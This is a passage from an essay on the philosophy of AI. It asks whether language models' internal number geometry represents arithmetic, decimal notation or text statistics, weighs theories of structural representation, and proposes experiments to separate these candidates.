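The closest match can change with the wording of a prompt. In Marjieh and colleagues' experiment, logarithmic distance predicted Llama-3.1-70B's similarity ratings better than edit distance in base 10, but edit distance was slightly better in base 4. The more natural description is that both quantities and strings influence the ratings in both bases, whereas the closest-match rule would imply that the ratings reflect only quantities in base 10 and only strings in base 4.

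Results also vary from layer to layer, but this is less of a problem because each layer has its own hidden states, which can represent different things. For example, a model could represent the sum 14 in one layer and the month February in a later one.

The comparison also favours candidates that come in many versions. Researchers can count co-occurrences within 2 words or 16, in an encyclopedia or in novels, and with or without a correction for frequency. The best of these versions has an advantage over a candidate with only one form, such as the difference between two numbers. A good fit also doesn't guarantee relevance. Williams imagines that distances in the activity of a frog's brain happen to match those among asteroids in a remote galaxy. If the closest match determined what is represented, a close enough coincidence would make the frog's brain states represent asteroids.

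A defender of the rule could exclude irrelevant candidates and use only the distance measure, numbers and layers that matter to the model's processing. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the model's use of its states the deciding factor. The closeness of the match then only helps to choose among the remaining candidates.

### Leaving room for error

*Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) lists several widely accepted requirements for explanations that appeal to representations. Among other things, such an explanation needs a principled way to assign definite contents to particular states, and it must allow for representations to be wrong. The closest-match rule is an attempt to meet the first requirement, but it makes the second hard to meet.

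If a model represents whatever structure its vectors match most closely, and every structure is a candidate, then no distortion counts as an error, because some structure always fits the distorted pattern exactly. Suppose the vectors form a perfect number line except that 57 and 58 have changed places. We would like to say that the model represents the order of the numbers and has made a mistake. But the closest match is an order in which 58 comes before 57, so by this standard the model has represented that order without error.

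If the only candidates are arithmetic, notation and text statistics, the swapped pair counts as an error because it matches none of them. But restricting the candidates doesn't help when a distortion makes the representation more like a rival candidate, as the kinks in the curve for years make it more like the statistics of Wikipedia. Each such deviation weakens the case that the model represents time. With enough of them, if we judged by resemblance alone, we would conclude that the model represents text statistics and makes few mistakes.

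Under the closest-match rule, a model represents whatever its geometry resembles most, so a small deviation from arithmetic may be enough to change what it represents. If arithmetical and textual distances, put on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, an even mixture of the two has a correlation of √[(1 + 0.9)/2], or about 0.97, with each. A model whose geometry drifted from arithmetic towards text would therefore stop representing arithmetic at that midpoint, while its correlation with arithmetic was still about 0.97. Because the rule would count any further drift as representing text, such a model could never represent numbers badly.

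In an example from Cummins, a map fits one city perfectly, but someone uses it to get around a slightly different city. If a map represents whatever it matches most closely, this one represents the first city and contains no errors. Yet the traveller takes wrong turns, and to explain them we have to compare the map with the second city, where the traveller is. The second city is the map's target because the traveller is using the map there, even though the first city is the better match.

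## What do theories that require use say is represented?

Many philosophers hold that a structural correspondence helps to determine what a system represents only when the system exploits it. This means that the system's processing depends on the correspondence, and that the correspondence explains why the system succeeds at some task. On this view, the way a language model uses its number geometry may determine what that geometry represents.

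### Similarity as a cause of success

The philosopher William Ramsey defended this approach in 2007, arguing that a state that merely reacts to some condition and passes on the effect is a causal link, not a representation. In his view, similarity between an internal model and the world matters when we need it to explain a system's success.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, turn this claim about explanation into one about causes. They hold that a structure represents its target only if changing the similarity between the two would change how well the system performs. Their main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with cells that respond to particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the layout of a maze the rat has learned. Distorting this pattern should make the rat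 worse at finding food, and the effect should grow with the distortion.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that success depends on the fit between the pattern in the brain and the maze, since the same pattern can help in one maze and hinder in another. This is their reply to the objection that such an experiment changes only the pattern, so the pattern alone explains the result. Number vectors can also succeed in one task and fail in another. A circle with ten positions gives the right last digit for 6 + 7 in base 10, where we write the answer as 13. In base 8 we write the answer as 15, so the same circle gives the wrong last digit, even though no vector has changed.

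Experimenters can't change arithmetic the way they can move a rat to another maze, so to vary how well a model's vectors match arithmetic, they have to change the vectors or give the model a different task. Kadlčík and colleagues reduced a model's addition errors by adjusting four of its embeddings, which is the right sort of evidence that the model exploits the wave pattern. But the adjustment probably brought the vectors closer to both arithmetic remainders and decimal digits, so it doesn't show which match helped.

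A representation needn't exactly match what it represents. A highly detailed map takes a lot of work to build and use, and it may fit accidental details, so beyond some point extra similarity stops helping. A number line that spaces large numbers more closely than small ones could therefore still represent quantities.

Some orderly sets of states fail the test. The shapes of a thermostat's metal strip have the same order as the temperatures, but the thermostat doesn't use that order. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine altering the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The thermostat would still work as long as each shape switched the furnace correctly. A language model could likewise store a separate response for each day of the week. Engels and colleagues showed that models use the weekday circle to identify the starting day, which is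 compatible with such a list of responses. Adding two angles would use the circle's structure, because the result depends on where the points lie in relation to each other.

Structural representations can also guide a system when what they represent is absent, as when a resting rat's place cells run through a route it could take later. When Llama-3.1-8B works out that six months after August is February, it computes 14 (8 + 6). That 14 has some of this independence, since it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

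### Sensitivity and success

Nicholas Shea's theory (2014, 2018) separates two conditions that Williams calls causal sensitivity and success relevance. A system is causally sensitive to a relation among its internal states if the relation affects later processing. A correspondence is relevant to success if it explains how the system manages to do what it does.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls fail the condition of causal sensitivity. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. If we ordered the calls by how high above the ground each predator usually is, the order would match a real relation among the predators. But the monkeys respond to each call without comparing it with the others, so in Shea's view the order represents nothing.

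Whether a language model is sensitive to a relation depends on its operations. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, notes that a transformer's attention parts compute dot products between vectors, which makes the relations between those vectors available to later steps. Williams cites an experiment in which a vector that a model used to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing", though adding it had no effect in 37% of cases. For numbers, the best evidence of sensitivity is the circles that GPT-J uses for addition and the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for both sums and calendar questions. The evidence is much weaker for the logarithmic number line in Llama's late layers.

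Success relevance can favour a correspondence that isn't the closest match. Suppose the pattern in a rat's hippocampus matched differences in light more accurately than it matched distances. Shea would still say that the pattern represents distances, because distances directly explain how the rat finds a short route to food. Differences in light could explain this only because light correlates with location.

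Not everyone thinks adding a requirement of use is enough. Artiga argues that, however we interpret the concept of structural representation, it is unclear whether it can serve the theoretical purposes philosophers expect it to serve. One difficulty, at least for language models, is saying what their task is.

### What counts as success for a language model?

Williams argues that we need to know what counts as success for a model before we can tell whether its match with the world is only a by-product of its match with text. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and kept writing "Warsaw", a model that answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict what people write while being wrong about the capital.

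Sums can't change in this way, but writers can get them wrong. A writer who adds 347 and 589 and forgets to carry from the units column gets 926 instead of 936. If most texts contained this mistake, 926 would be the best prediction, even though the correct sum would still be 936.

Williams follows Shea in deciding between such descriptions of a task by looking at what made the system behave as it does. A frog, for example, snaps at small dark things that fly past because such things were usually food, so it succeeds when it catches food and fails when it catches a pellet. Both natural selection and learning from feedback can establish a habit in this way.

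Pretraining, the initial training to predict the next token, reinforces a false continuation as much as a true one if writers produce both equally often. Williams concludes that the task of a model with no further training is to produce probable text.

Later training on human ratings gives a model a different task. Developers typically ask raters to prefer honest and helpful answers, so this training reinforces true answers partly because they are true. Correctness has an even more direct effect when a program checks the model's answers to mathematical problems during training.

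Neither kind of feedback depends only on whether the answer is correct. A rater who also forgets to carry will approve 926. A checking program may only compare the model's output with a stored string, which rewards a particular numeral. If it also accepts "nine hundred and thirty-six", it comes closer to rewarding the number, however it is written.

It is also unclear how far later training can change the content of states that formed earlier. A model may learn to add during pretraining, and later training may mostly affect how it presents its answers. A defender of Williams's view could reply that feedback can give a mechanism a function by preserving it as well as by creating it. This reply works only if training on correct answers helps preserve the mechanism for addition.

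We may know a model's overall task without knowing what its internal states represent. Williams imagines a pretrained model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. The model could represent the true capitals and then adjust its answer to match the writer's likely mistake. Similarly, a model imitating a careless pupil could work out 936 and then leave out the carry. Or both models could rely directly on associations between words or numerals. A model whose only task is to produce probable text might therefore still exploit a correspondence with arithmetic, and Williams proposes an intervention to test whether it does.

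### From predicting text to tracking sums

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also think that structural correspondence is not enough and that training on human ratings can supply what else is needed. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. A model whose function is to give true answers misrepresents something when it gives a false one.

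They suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can create such a function where fixed rules determine what is correct, as in board games. Learning the rules may be the most efficient way to predict the next move in a transcript, and a model that learns them also has the function of predicting legal moves.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, consider Othello-GPT a good example of an exploited correspondence. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a map of the board in the model's hidden states. When they changed the colour of a disc on this map, the model predicted moves that were legal in the altered position.

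Arithmetic resembles Othello in that its rules determine the right answer. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was pretrained to predict them. But they also report evidence that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent procedure. They say it is more controversial whether language models exploit correspondences with the real world.

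Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They compare training with natural selection because training preserves weights that reduce prediction errors. If understanding physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook, training can select for states that track physical facts. They accept that structure alone can't determine what a state refers to, so their account also relies on function.

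Williams, by contrast, claims only that a pretrained model could use a representation of the world in this way. Tracking the world would help with prediction, but that doesn't show that a particular model does it, since a large enough set of shortcuts might predict the same text.

### What the number states could be about

The case for arithmetic content is strongest for sums. After "347 + 589 =", the most probable continuation is normally 936, because that is the sum. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and any training text is likely to contain sums for only a tiny fraction of them. If a model can add new pairs correctly, a correspondence with addition can explain its success where the frequencies of those particular sums in text can't. Occasional errors are compatible with this explanation. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators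 that aren't there, because a false alarm does them little harm, yet their internal states still represent predators.

The theories that Millière and Buckner survey require a state to carry information about what it represents, which they describe as a causal relation. But numbers don't seem to cause anything. A model's states can have an indirect causal relation to a dozen eggs that someone counted and wrote about, but hardly to the number twelve. Shea's theory avoids this problem because a structural correspondence can explain success without carrying such information. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may lie entirely in their relations to other expressions. If numerals are similar, learning the structure of arithmetic could be enough for their meaning. But "and" doesn't refer to any object, so the comparison better supports the idea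 that a model's number states are meaningful than the idea that they refer to numbers.

One argument for text content is that pretraining responds only to text. Text content also makes sense of some results that are puzzling if models only track quantities, such as the surplus of 1s among wrong digits. But past frequencies can't explain a model's success on a new sum, because a new sum has none. A defender would have to appeal to what people would write if they met the sum, and people would write 936 because they can add. The intermediate 14 in the month question is also hard to explain this way, since people who write that February comes six months after August have no reason to mention 14.

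The model's internal states for numbers might represent numerals rather than quantities. Models add by representing numbers on circles whose periods come from base 10, and changing the base or the tokens can change this geometry. Column-by-column addition turns strings of digits into other strings, so a model that follows this procedure will add correctly even if nothing in it stands for a quantity.

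People who add on paper also follow such a procedure, but we don't usually conclude that they are thinking only about numerals. The notation may be part of how a system represents numbers rather than what it represents, just as a map can represent hills with brown ink without being about ink. The decimal circles in Llama-3.1-8B also work for "six months after August", which contains no numerals. Even if the model converts such words into an internal decimal code, a code used for words, months and digits alike is not about any one kind of written symbol.

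Shea's discussion of counting suggests how a sequence of words can acquire arithmetical content. A child who has just learned "one, two, three" by rote has a sequence that matches the successor relation, but only starts to use that match when counting things. A language model doesn't count objects, but it may use its number states to answer questions about how many there are.

Different parts of one model could also represent different things. Mallory argues that a neural network may contain several systems of representation. Some states may be arbitrary labels, others may be ordered in a way that mirrors an order in the world, and only some take part in operations that use the relations between them. In a language model, an embedding might represent a token, a hidden state in a middle layer might represent a sum, and a state in the last layer might represent the probability of the next token.

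The calendar experiments support such a division. When Llama-3.1-8B named the wrong month, its hidden state in layer 18 often held the right sum. Millière and Buckner describe a test for whether an error comes from misrepresentation. Researchers check whether the internal state has the wrong value, correct it, and see whether the output improves. By this test, many of the wrong months don't come from misrepresented sums. But the test assumes a standard of correctness, because we can call the 14 in layer 18 right only if we already take that state to represent the sum.

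Dividing a model into parts also makes it easy to give each part whatever content it matches best, which would bring back the problems of relying on resemblance. Training adjusts all the parts to reduce a single error, so they don't obviously have tasks of their own. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski partly answer this by deriving a component's function from its contribution to the larger mechanism, as the heart's function is to pump blood. On this view, the division is reasonable if interventions show that the parts contribute differently. The experiments on layer 18 show this for one kind of calculation in one model.

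Finally, there may be no fact about which candidate a state represents. With the last-digit circle, any change that improves the match with remainders also improves the match with written digits. Shea accepts that several correspondences can be equally good explanations, in which case the content is indeterminate between them.

But two correspondences that coincide in one task may differ in another. If a model can also answer in Roman numerals, the state for 14 has to lead to "XIV", which ends in V. The remainder after dividing by 10 is still 4, so a state that works for both notations can't simply represent the last written character. Indeterminacy is therefore more plausible for a small model that can only do decimal sums than for one that uses the same states in many ways.

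### The text or the sum?

Arithmetic affects a language model only indirectly. A writer works out that 347 and 589 make 936 and writes the numeral, the numeral becomes part of the training text, and training makes the matching token more probable. The model's state could represent the text, which is the nearer cause, or the sum, which is the more distant one. Philosophers have the same difficulty with a frog's visual state, which could represent a pattern of light on its retina or the food further away.

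The frog's history favours food, the far link, as what is represented, because the habit was useful for getting food. Pretraining seems to favour the near link, the token in the text, over the sum. Only the token affects the weights, and if the text had contained 926, training would have made 926 more probable. The sum therefore contributes to the model's success only because it correlates with the text. Light is a poor candidate in Shea's rat example for the same reason.

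But that argument is about one sum at a time. Across many sums, the tokens that follow the equals sign have little in common except that they are the right answers. To describe this pattern without mentioning addition, we would have to list each problem with its usual continuation, and the list wouldn't cover new problems.

In Shea's theory, an outcome counts as a task only if feedback has established it and the system can achieve it in a range of circumstances. In a pretrained model, the text explains the feedback, but addition explains why the model succeeds with unfamiliar numbers. The two requirements therefore support different answers about what the model represents, and it isn't clear from the theory which should prevail.

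Experiments with hidden variables might settle whether models represent arithmetic or the statistics of text. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. The models received only the outputs, but the geometry of their internal vectors matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. The vectors also held information about outputs beyond the next one.

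For a written sum, the hidden variable could be the correct answer. Suppose 97 writers in 100 get their sums right and the other 3 forget to carry from the ones column. The best prediction after "347 + 589 =" is then 936 with a probability of 97% and 926 with a probability of 3%. A model could store these probabilities for every problem, or it could compute the sum and then adjust for the usual rate of mistakes. The second method takes far less storage and works for new problems. In a model that used it, one state would track the correct sum and a later one would track what people write.

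This favours the far link, but not conclusively. The ideal observer's probabilities are also exactly what is needed to predict the rest of the sequence, so the same geometry summarises the text to come. If two hidden states always lead to the same text, training on that text doesn't teach a model to distinguish them. The experiment is therefore compatible with the view that the vectors represent future text.

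The argument also depends on what produced the text. In a list of solved sums, arithmetic largely determines which numeral comes next. In a sentence about prices or appointments, the hidden variable may instead be a preference for round numbers or the time shops open. The argument can therefore support the claim that the states a model uses in sums represent arithmetic, but not the claim that its number states do so in general.

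The table shows what each theory implies about the number states a model uses when it adds. The theories' authors don't draw these conclusions. "Decimal notation" here means that the states are about numerals, not merely that the model uses a decimal method.

| Theory | Arithmetic | Decimal notation | Text statistics | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance alone (Cummins) | Yes, if the match is exact | Yes, if the match is exact | Yes, if the match is exact | Which structures are isomorphic to the states |
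| Gładziejewski and Miłkowski | Likely, if the model adds by using relations between vectors | Possible | Doubtful for new sums | Which similarity, when it changes, changes the model's performance |
| Shea, for a pretrained model | Supported by success on new sums | Undecided where digits and remainders coincide | Supported by the feedback in training | Whether feedback or success in new cases matters more |
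| Williams, for a pretrained model | Possible as an intermediate step | Possible | Possible | Whether the model computes the sum on the way to a probable token |
| Williams, after training on correct answers | More likely | Possible | Less likely | Which match, when it improves, makes true answers more frequent |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Plausible after training on truthful answers, more speculative before | Possible for states that only help to predict tokens | Possible for states that only help to predict tokens | Whether training gives the states a function beyond predicting tokens |
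| Goldstein and Levinstein | Likely | Possible | Unlikely to be the whole content | Whether training selected the states because they track sums |

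## What experiments could separate arithmetic from text statistics?

If a structural correspondence determines content only when a model uses it, an experiment could test which of several correspondences the model uses. Williams outlines one with countries and their capitals. Researchers would adjust the vectors in one layer so that the relations among them more closely match the true pairing of countries and capitals. Separately, they would adjust the original vectors to more closely match how people use these names in text. If the model uses the match with the real capitals, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second, and weakening that match should harm performance more than weakening the match with text.

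An adjustment can favour one structure over the other only if the two differ somewhere. Williams thinks they probably do, since writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja.

The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. A purely pretrained model should be scored on the probability it assigns to what people actually write, while a model that has also trained on human ratings should be scored on accuracy. The same experiment could therefore give different results before and after the training on ratings.

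The closest study to this experiment that Williams cites is from 2023, when Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the hidden states of two models. Shifting the states away from the true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although neither model had been trained on human ratings. They also didn't test a rival structure such as co-occurrence. Shifting the states away from a city's true position may also shift them away from the text statistics, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the models were using the states' match to true positions or to text statistics.

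### A version for numbers

An experimenter would adapt the test by choosing numbers for which arithmetic and text statistics predict different results. The table compares four pairs, using base-10 logarithms. The differences in frequency come from Pajot and colleagues' English figures for the effects of size and divisibility.

| Pair | Difference in log value | Difference in log frequency | Single-character edits |
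|---|---|---|---|
| 49 and 51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 13 and 49 | 0.58 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 49 and 50 | 0.01 | 1.22 | 2 |
| 13 and 50 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 2 |

Comparing 49 with 51 and with 13 does little to separate value from frequency, because 49 is close to 51 and far from 13 in both. Comparing 50 with 49 and with 13 is more useful, since 50 is close to 49 in value but close to 13 in frequency. The numbers in each of the four pairs are two edits apart, so edit distance can't explain any difference between the pairs.

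Frequency is only one kind of text statistic. A full experiment would also measure how much two numerals differ in the words they co-occur with, preferably in the model's training corpus. This limits the test to models with public training data.

The experimenter then builds a target matrix for each candidate, which is a table of how far apart each pair of numbers should be, and compares it with the distances between the model's hidden states. Let g_i be the direction in which a small shift of the hidden state h_i, for number i, most increases the correlation between the model's distances and the target. The shifted state is

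h_i + ε·g_i / √(Σ ‖g_j‖²), summed over all the numbers j.

Dividing by the square root gives the shifts a total size of ε whatever the target, so neither candidate benefits from a larger disturbance.

The two targets are correlated, so shifting the vectors towards one usually brings them closer to the other too. To prevent this, the experimenter can remove the part of the arithmetic shift that lies along the text shift, and the part of the text shift that lies along the original arithmetic shift. If the shifts are small, each then improves one match and leaves the other almost unchanged.

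Even then, shifts of equal size may not improve the two matches equally, because vectors that already fit the text closely have less room to improve. The experimenter should therefore also report the change in performance per unit of correlation gained. Since training may have left little to improve, shifts in the opposite direction may be more informative, as they were for Chen and colleagues. Random shifts of the same size would show how much any disturbance harms performance.

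The test needs one score for the probability the model assigns to the text that actually follows and another for correctness. The two scores nearly always agree on ordinary sums, so the test also needs some prompts on which they differ, such as the homework of a pupil who forgets to carry. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic shift helps more on the score that suits the model's training | The model exploits its match with arithmetic |
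| The text shift helps more on that score | The model exploits its match with text, and the match with arithmetic may be a by-product |
| The arithmetic shift raises correctness and the text shift raises the probability of the actual text | The answer depends on training, with text favoured for a purely pretrained model and arithmetic for one trained to give correct answers |
| Both shifts help equally | The chosen numbers don't separate the candidates, or the content is indeterminate |
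| Neither shift has more effect than a random one | Later layers probably don't use these distances |

Even a purely pretrained model could produce the first result, because it may predict the text by computing the sum. A model could also rely on arithmetic when it adds and on text statistics when it completes a sentence about a price, so experiments should test both tasks.

Researchers have carried out only parts of this experiment on numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted four embeddings towards a wave pattern but didn't adjust them towards a rival pattern for comparison. *Arithmetic in the Wild* swapped one number's state for another's, which doesn't vary how well the whole geometry matches arithmetic or text statistics. Nobody appears to have compared a shift towards arithmetic with an equal shift towards text statistics.

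### Holding the text fixed

A cheaper test uses the same matrices but leaves the model alone. Suppose the distances between a model's vectors have a correlation of 0.9 with the text distances and 0.8 with the arithmetical distances, and that the text and arithmetical distances have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. These figures are invented. The partial correlation between model and arithmetic, with text held fixed, is

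(r_MA − r_MT·r_TA) / √[(1 − r_MT²)(1 − r_TA²)].

If the model resembled arithmetic only through the text, we would expect its correlation with arithmetic to be 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, the product of the model–text and text–arithmetic correlations. The actual correlation is 0.8, which is 0.035 higher. Dividing this difference by √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.85²)), which is about 0.23, gives a partial correlation between model and arithmetic of about 0.15 with text held fixed. If we hold arithmetic fixed instead, the correlation between model and text is still about 0.70. The high correlation with arithmetic is therefore mostly due to the text.

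Errors in measuring the text statistics can distort this test. Suppose the model resembles arithmetic only through the text, so the true partial correlation with arithmetic is zero. If noise reduces the correlation between the experimenter's text matrix and the true one to 0.9, the measured partial correlation is about 0.38. Co-occurrence counts for rare numerals are bound to be noisy, while arithmetical distances are exact, so the error biases the test towards arithmetic. Such noise could easily produce a partial correlation of 0.15.

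Partial correlation also doesn't show whether the model uses the resemblance it measures, because it depends only on the positions of the vectors. It would be the same if no later layer used them. In the invented example, most of the match with text might come from a frequency direction that the model ignores when it adds. The small remaining match with arithmetic might be what lets the model add correctly.

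*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to ordinary words. It tests whether models' similarity matrices reflect how concrete a word's meaning is, after controlling for the word's frequency, length and similarity in spelling to other words. The partial correlation was 0.29 for word2vec and 0.06 for GPT-2.

Marjieh and colleagues compared numerical value with edit distance, but not with co-occurrence. Štefánik and colleagues compared the similarity matrices of different models' number embeddings and found that they agreed more closely than those for random word pieces. This agreement doesn't favour either arithmetic or text statistics, because the models learned from similar texts, including texts about the same numbers.

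### True sums with altered frequencies

Changing the training text could show whether the number geometry depends on frequency. Researchers could repeat selected documents and sums to make large numerals as common as small ones, or more common, while keeping every sum true. If the number line is compressed because common numbers get more room, equal frequencies should make it even, and reversed frequencies should give large numbers more room than small ones. If the compression comes from arithmetic, the spacing should stay the same.

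Fu and colleagues did almost the opposite when they preserved the numerals' frequencies and removed their contexts. *Transformers know more than they can tell*, a 2025 paper on the Collatz sequence, comes closer to the proposed design. Each step of the sequence halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds one. Models learned from 600 million correct examples to predict the result of many such steps at once. Inputs that require long calculations are normally rare, so the researchers made them more common in some models' training data. With this change, models given numbers in odd bases learned almost nothing, and those given numbers in even bases did no better than without it.

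How often each example appears in training can therefore affect learning even when every answer is correct. But the comparison measured accuracy, not geometry. The loss of accuracy would also complicate an experiment on number lines, because if a model trained on altered frequencies had a different number line, that might be because it had failed to learn to add.

Some evidence from outside arithmetic suggests that frequency affects how models represent true facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single linear formula approximates how a model gets from the hidden state for the first item to the answer. The more often the paired items appeared together in training, the better the researchers tended to be able to use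 the formula to change the model's answers (a correlation of 0.82). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the formula usually worked well once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether early or late in training.

These results are correlational, and they concern facts that, unlike sums, a model has to memorise one by one. They still suggest that an experimenter who makes some numerals rarer should keep them common enough for the model to learn, because otherwise a missing pattern may only reflect a lack of examples.

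### False sums with natural frequencies

Researchers could also do the reverse, leaving the frequencies of numerals unchanged but making the sums false according to a rule. They would have to select the problems so that each numeral appears as an answer about as often as before. They could then test whether the geometry follows true addition or the false rule.

The choice of rule matters, because some false rules have the same structure as addition. Suppose every answer in the corpus is one too high, so that

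a ⊕ b = a + b + 1.

The rule a ⊕ b = a + b + 1 becomes ordinary addition if we relabel each number n as n + 1, since (a + 1) + (b + 1) = (a ⊕ b) + 1. A model could therefore learn this rule with the same circles it uses for addition, each rotated by one step. The distances between its number vectors could stay the same, even though all its answers would be wrong as ordinary sums.

A better rule is to add each column of digits but never carry, which makes 347 and 589 add up to 826. The last digit is still correct, so circles for single digits would remain useful, but a number line would not, because two large numbers can have a small "sum", as when 50 and 59 give 9. If the states the model uses for these sums kept the digit circles but lost the number line, the geometry would have followed the rule in the text rather than true addition.

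*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) includes a more extreme version of this experiment, in which small models learned an addition table with shuffled answers that followed no numerical rule. Their number embeddings neither separated odd from even numbers nor placed the numbers in order. But models trained on ordinary addition alone also showed only weak structure of this kind, so shuffling had little structure to remove. The embeddings showed much clearer order and parity when the models learned a product task instead.

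Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, made true and false answers compete. Transformers learned from mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov scored them by

P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false_i)],

where the sum includes every wrong solution that the procedure for generating errors could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

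Comparing the correct answer with just one wrong answer would be misleading. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest equally among ten mistakes, so each gets 5%. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any one mistake, even though the model is equally likely to be right or wrong. Anyone running a false-sum experiment on numbers would need to avoid the same error.

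When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions. When the mistakes followed one consistent rule, it assigned them 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were of equal length. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, also showed no clear preference between the true and false rules. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem, where the 86-million-parameter model assigned 55.6% to correct solutions.

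Next-token prediction thus seems to give true mathematics little advantage over an equally common and consistent false rule. This fits the view that a pretrained model's task is to produce probable text. But Krestnikov measured only outputs, so a model might still compute the true answer in one layer and change it in a later one. Testing for this would require simpler problems, since even the 86-million-parameter models never answered a multi-step arithmetic problem correctly.

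*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) provides software for a smaller version of the experiment, covering the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. Researchers train a model on the correct answers, train a copy on a fixed false answer for each sum, and record the probability of every answer from 2 to 36. They can also train copies on 57 sums that follow a false rule and test them on the remaining 24.

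One rule adds a constant to each correct sum, so it has the same structure as addition. Another adds 18 to the correct sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise. Under this rule, 5 + 3 gives 26, but 3 + 5 gives 17. No relabelling can turn it into addition, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter in addition. Each rule has a control with similar answers but no pattern, which shows how many answers a model would get right by chance. The manual presents no results, and the software doesn't examine vectors, but an experimenter could also compare distance matrices before and after training.

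### Rare and unseen numerals

An experiment could compare how accurately a model places rare and common numerals. Arithmetic gives every number a definite position, however rarely people write it, but text statistics provide little information about a rare numeral. If the model places rare numerals as accurately as common ones, counts for the individual numerals can't explain the geometry of its representations.

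*Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems* (2026) trains artificial learners on the numbers 1 to 99, with frequencies proportional to 1/n², then tests them with every number weighted equally. The numbers from 50 to 99 make up about 0.6% of the training but half of the test. A similar experiment on language models would show whether they extend a pattern to numerals they have seldom encountered.

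*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compares common and rare numbers in text-embedding models and finds no consistent advantage for the common ones. This is some evidence against a strong dependence on frequency. But the comparison assumes that numbers with shorter embeddings are more common, which is only a rough guide, instead of using actual counts.

If a numeral that a model has never encountered has its own token, training has given that token's vector no information about the number, so the model should fail under any theory. If the numeral consists of several familiar tokens, as a new nine-digit number does, the model can work out its value from the digits. Success would then rule out memorised statistics for that numeral, but the model could still be relying on a representation of decimal notation. To separate arithmetic from notation, experimenters would have to write the same unfamiliar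 numbers in other ways, such as in words or in another base.

### Invented digits

Psychologists have varied how often people see number symbols without changing the numbers the symbols stand for. People are slower and make more mistakes when they compare large digits, such as 8 and 9, than small ones, such as 1 and 2 (the size effect). They also find close digits, such as 5 and 6, harder to compare than distant ones, such as 1 and 9 (the distance effect). A compressed mental number line would explain both effects, but experience might too, since people encounter small digits more often.

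Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, taught students unfamiliar symbols for the numbers 1 to 9 and asked them which of two symbols stood for the larger number. Fourteen students saw all the symbols equally often, while another 13 saw each symbol with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n, where n was the number it stood for, so the symbol for 1 was about ten times as common as the symbol for 9.

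When the students saw the new symbols equally often, they showed a distance effect but no detectable size effect. When the frequencies were unequal, both effects appeared, and responses slowed by roughly 28 to 50 milliseconds for each unit added to the sum of the two numbers. The size effect therefore depended on how often the students saw the symbols, although it had seemed to come from the numbers themselves. The groups were small, however, and a test of whether the new symbols brought the corresponding numbers to mind was inconclusive in the equal-frequency group.

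A second experiment tests two distance matrices against each other, as the design for language models would. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, taught 19 students symbols for only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. The numbers 3 and 7 differ by four but are neighbours in the set. The symbol for 3 was the larger in 40% of its comparisons and the symbol for 7 in 60%, the same 20-point difference as between 2 and 3.

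Distances based on these response statistics accounted for 79% of the variation in reaction times, compared with 54% for distances in value. The two measures fit error rates equally well. In a repetition with 32 students, the response statistics again fit reaction times better, but value fit error rates better.

A similar experiment on a language model would add new tokens to its vocabulary, teach it which numbers they stand for, and then use them in text with controlled frequencies. If the new tokens' vectors followed the frequencies, text statistics would be the cause. If they followed the numbers' values, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might only have copied the arrangement of its familiar numerals, which could itself come from text. Krajcsi and Kojouharova recognise the same limitation in their experiment, since students could have carried over the associations of ordinary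 digits.

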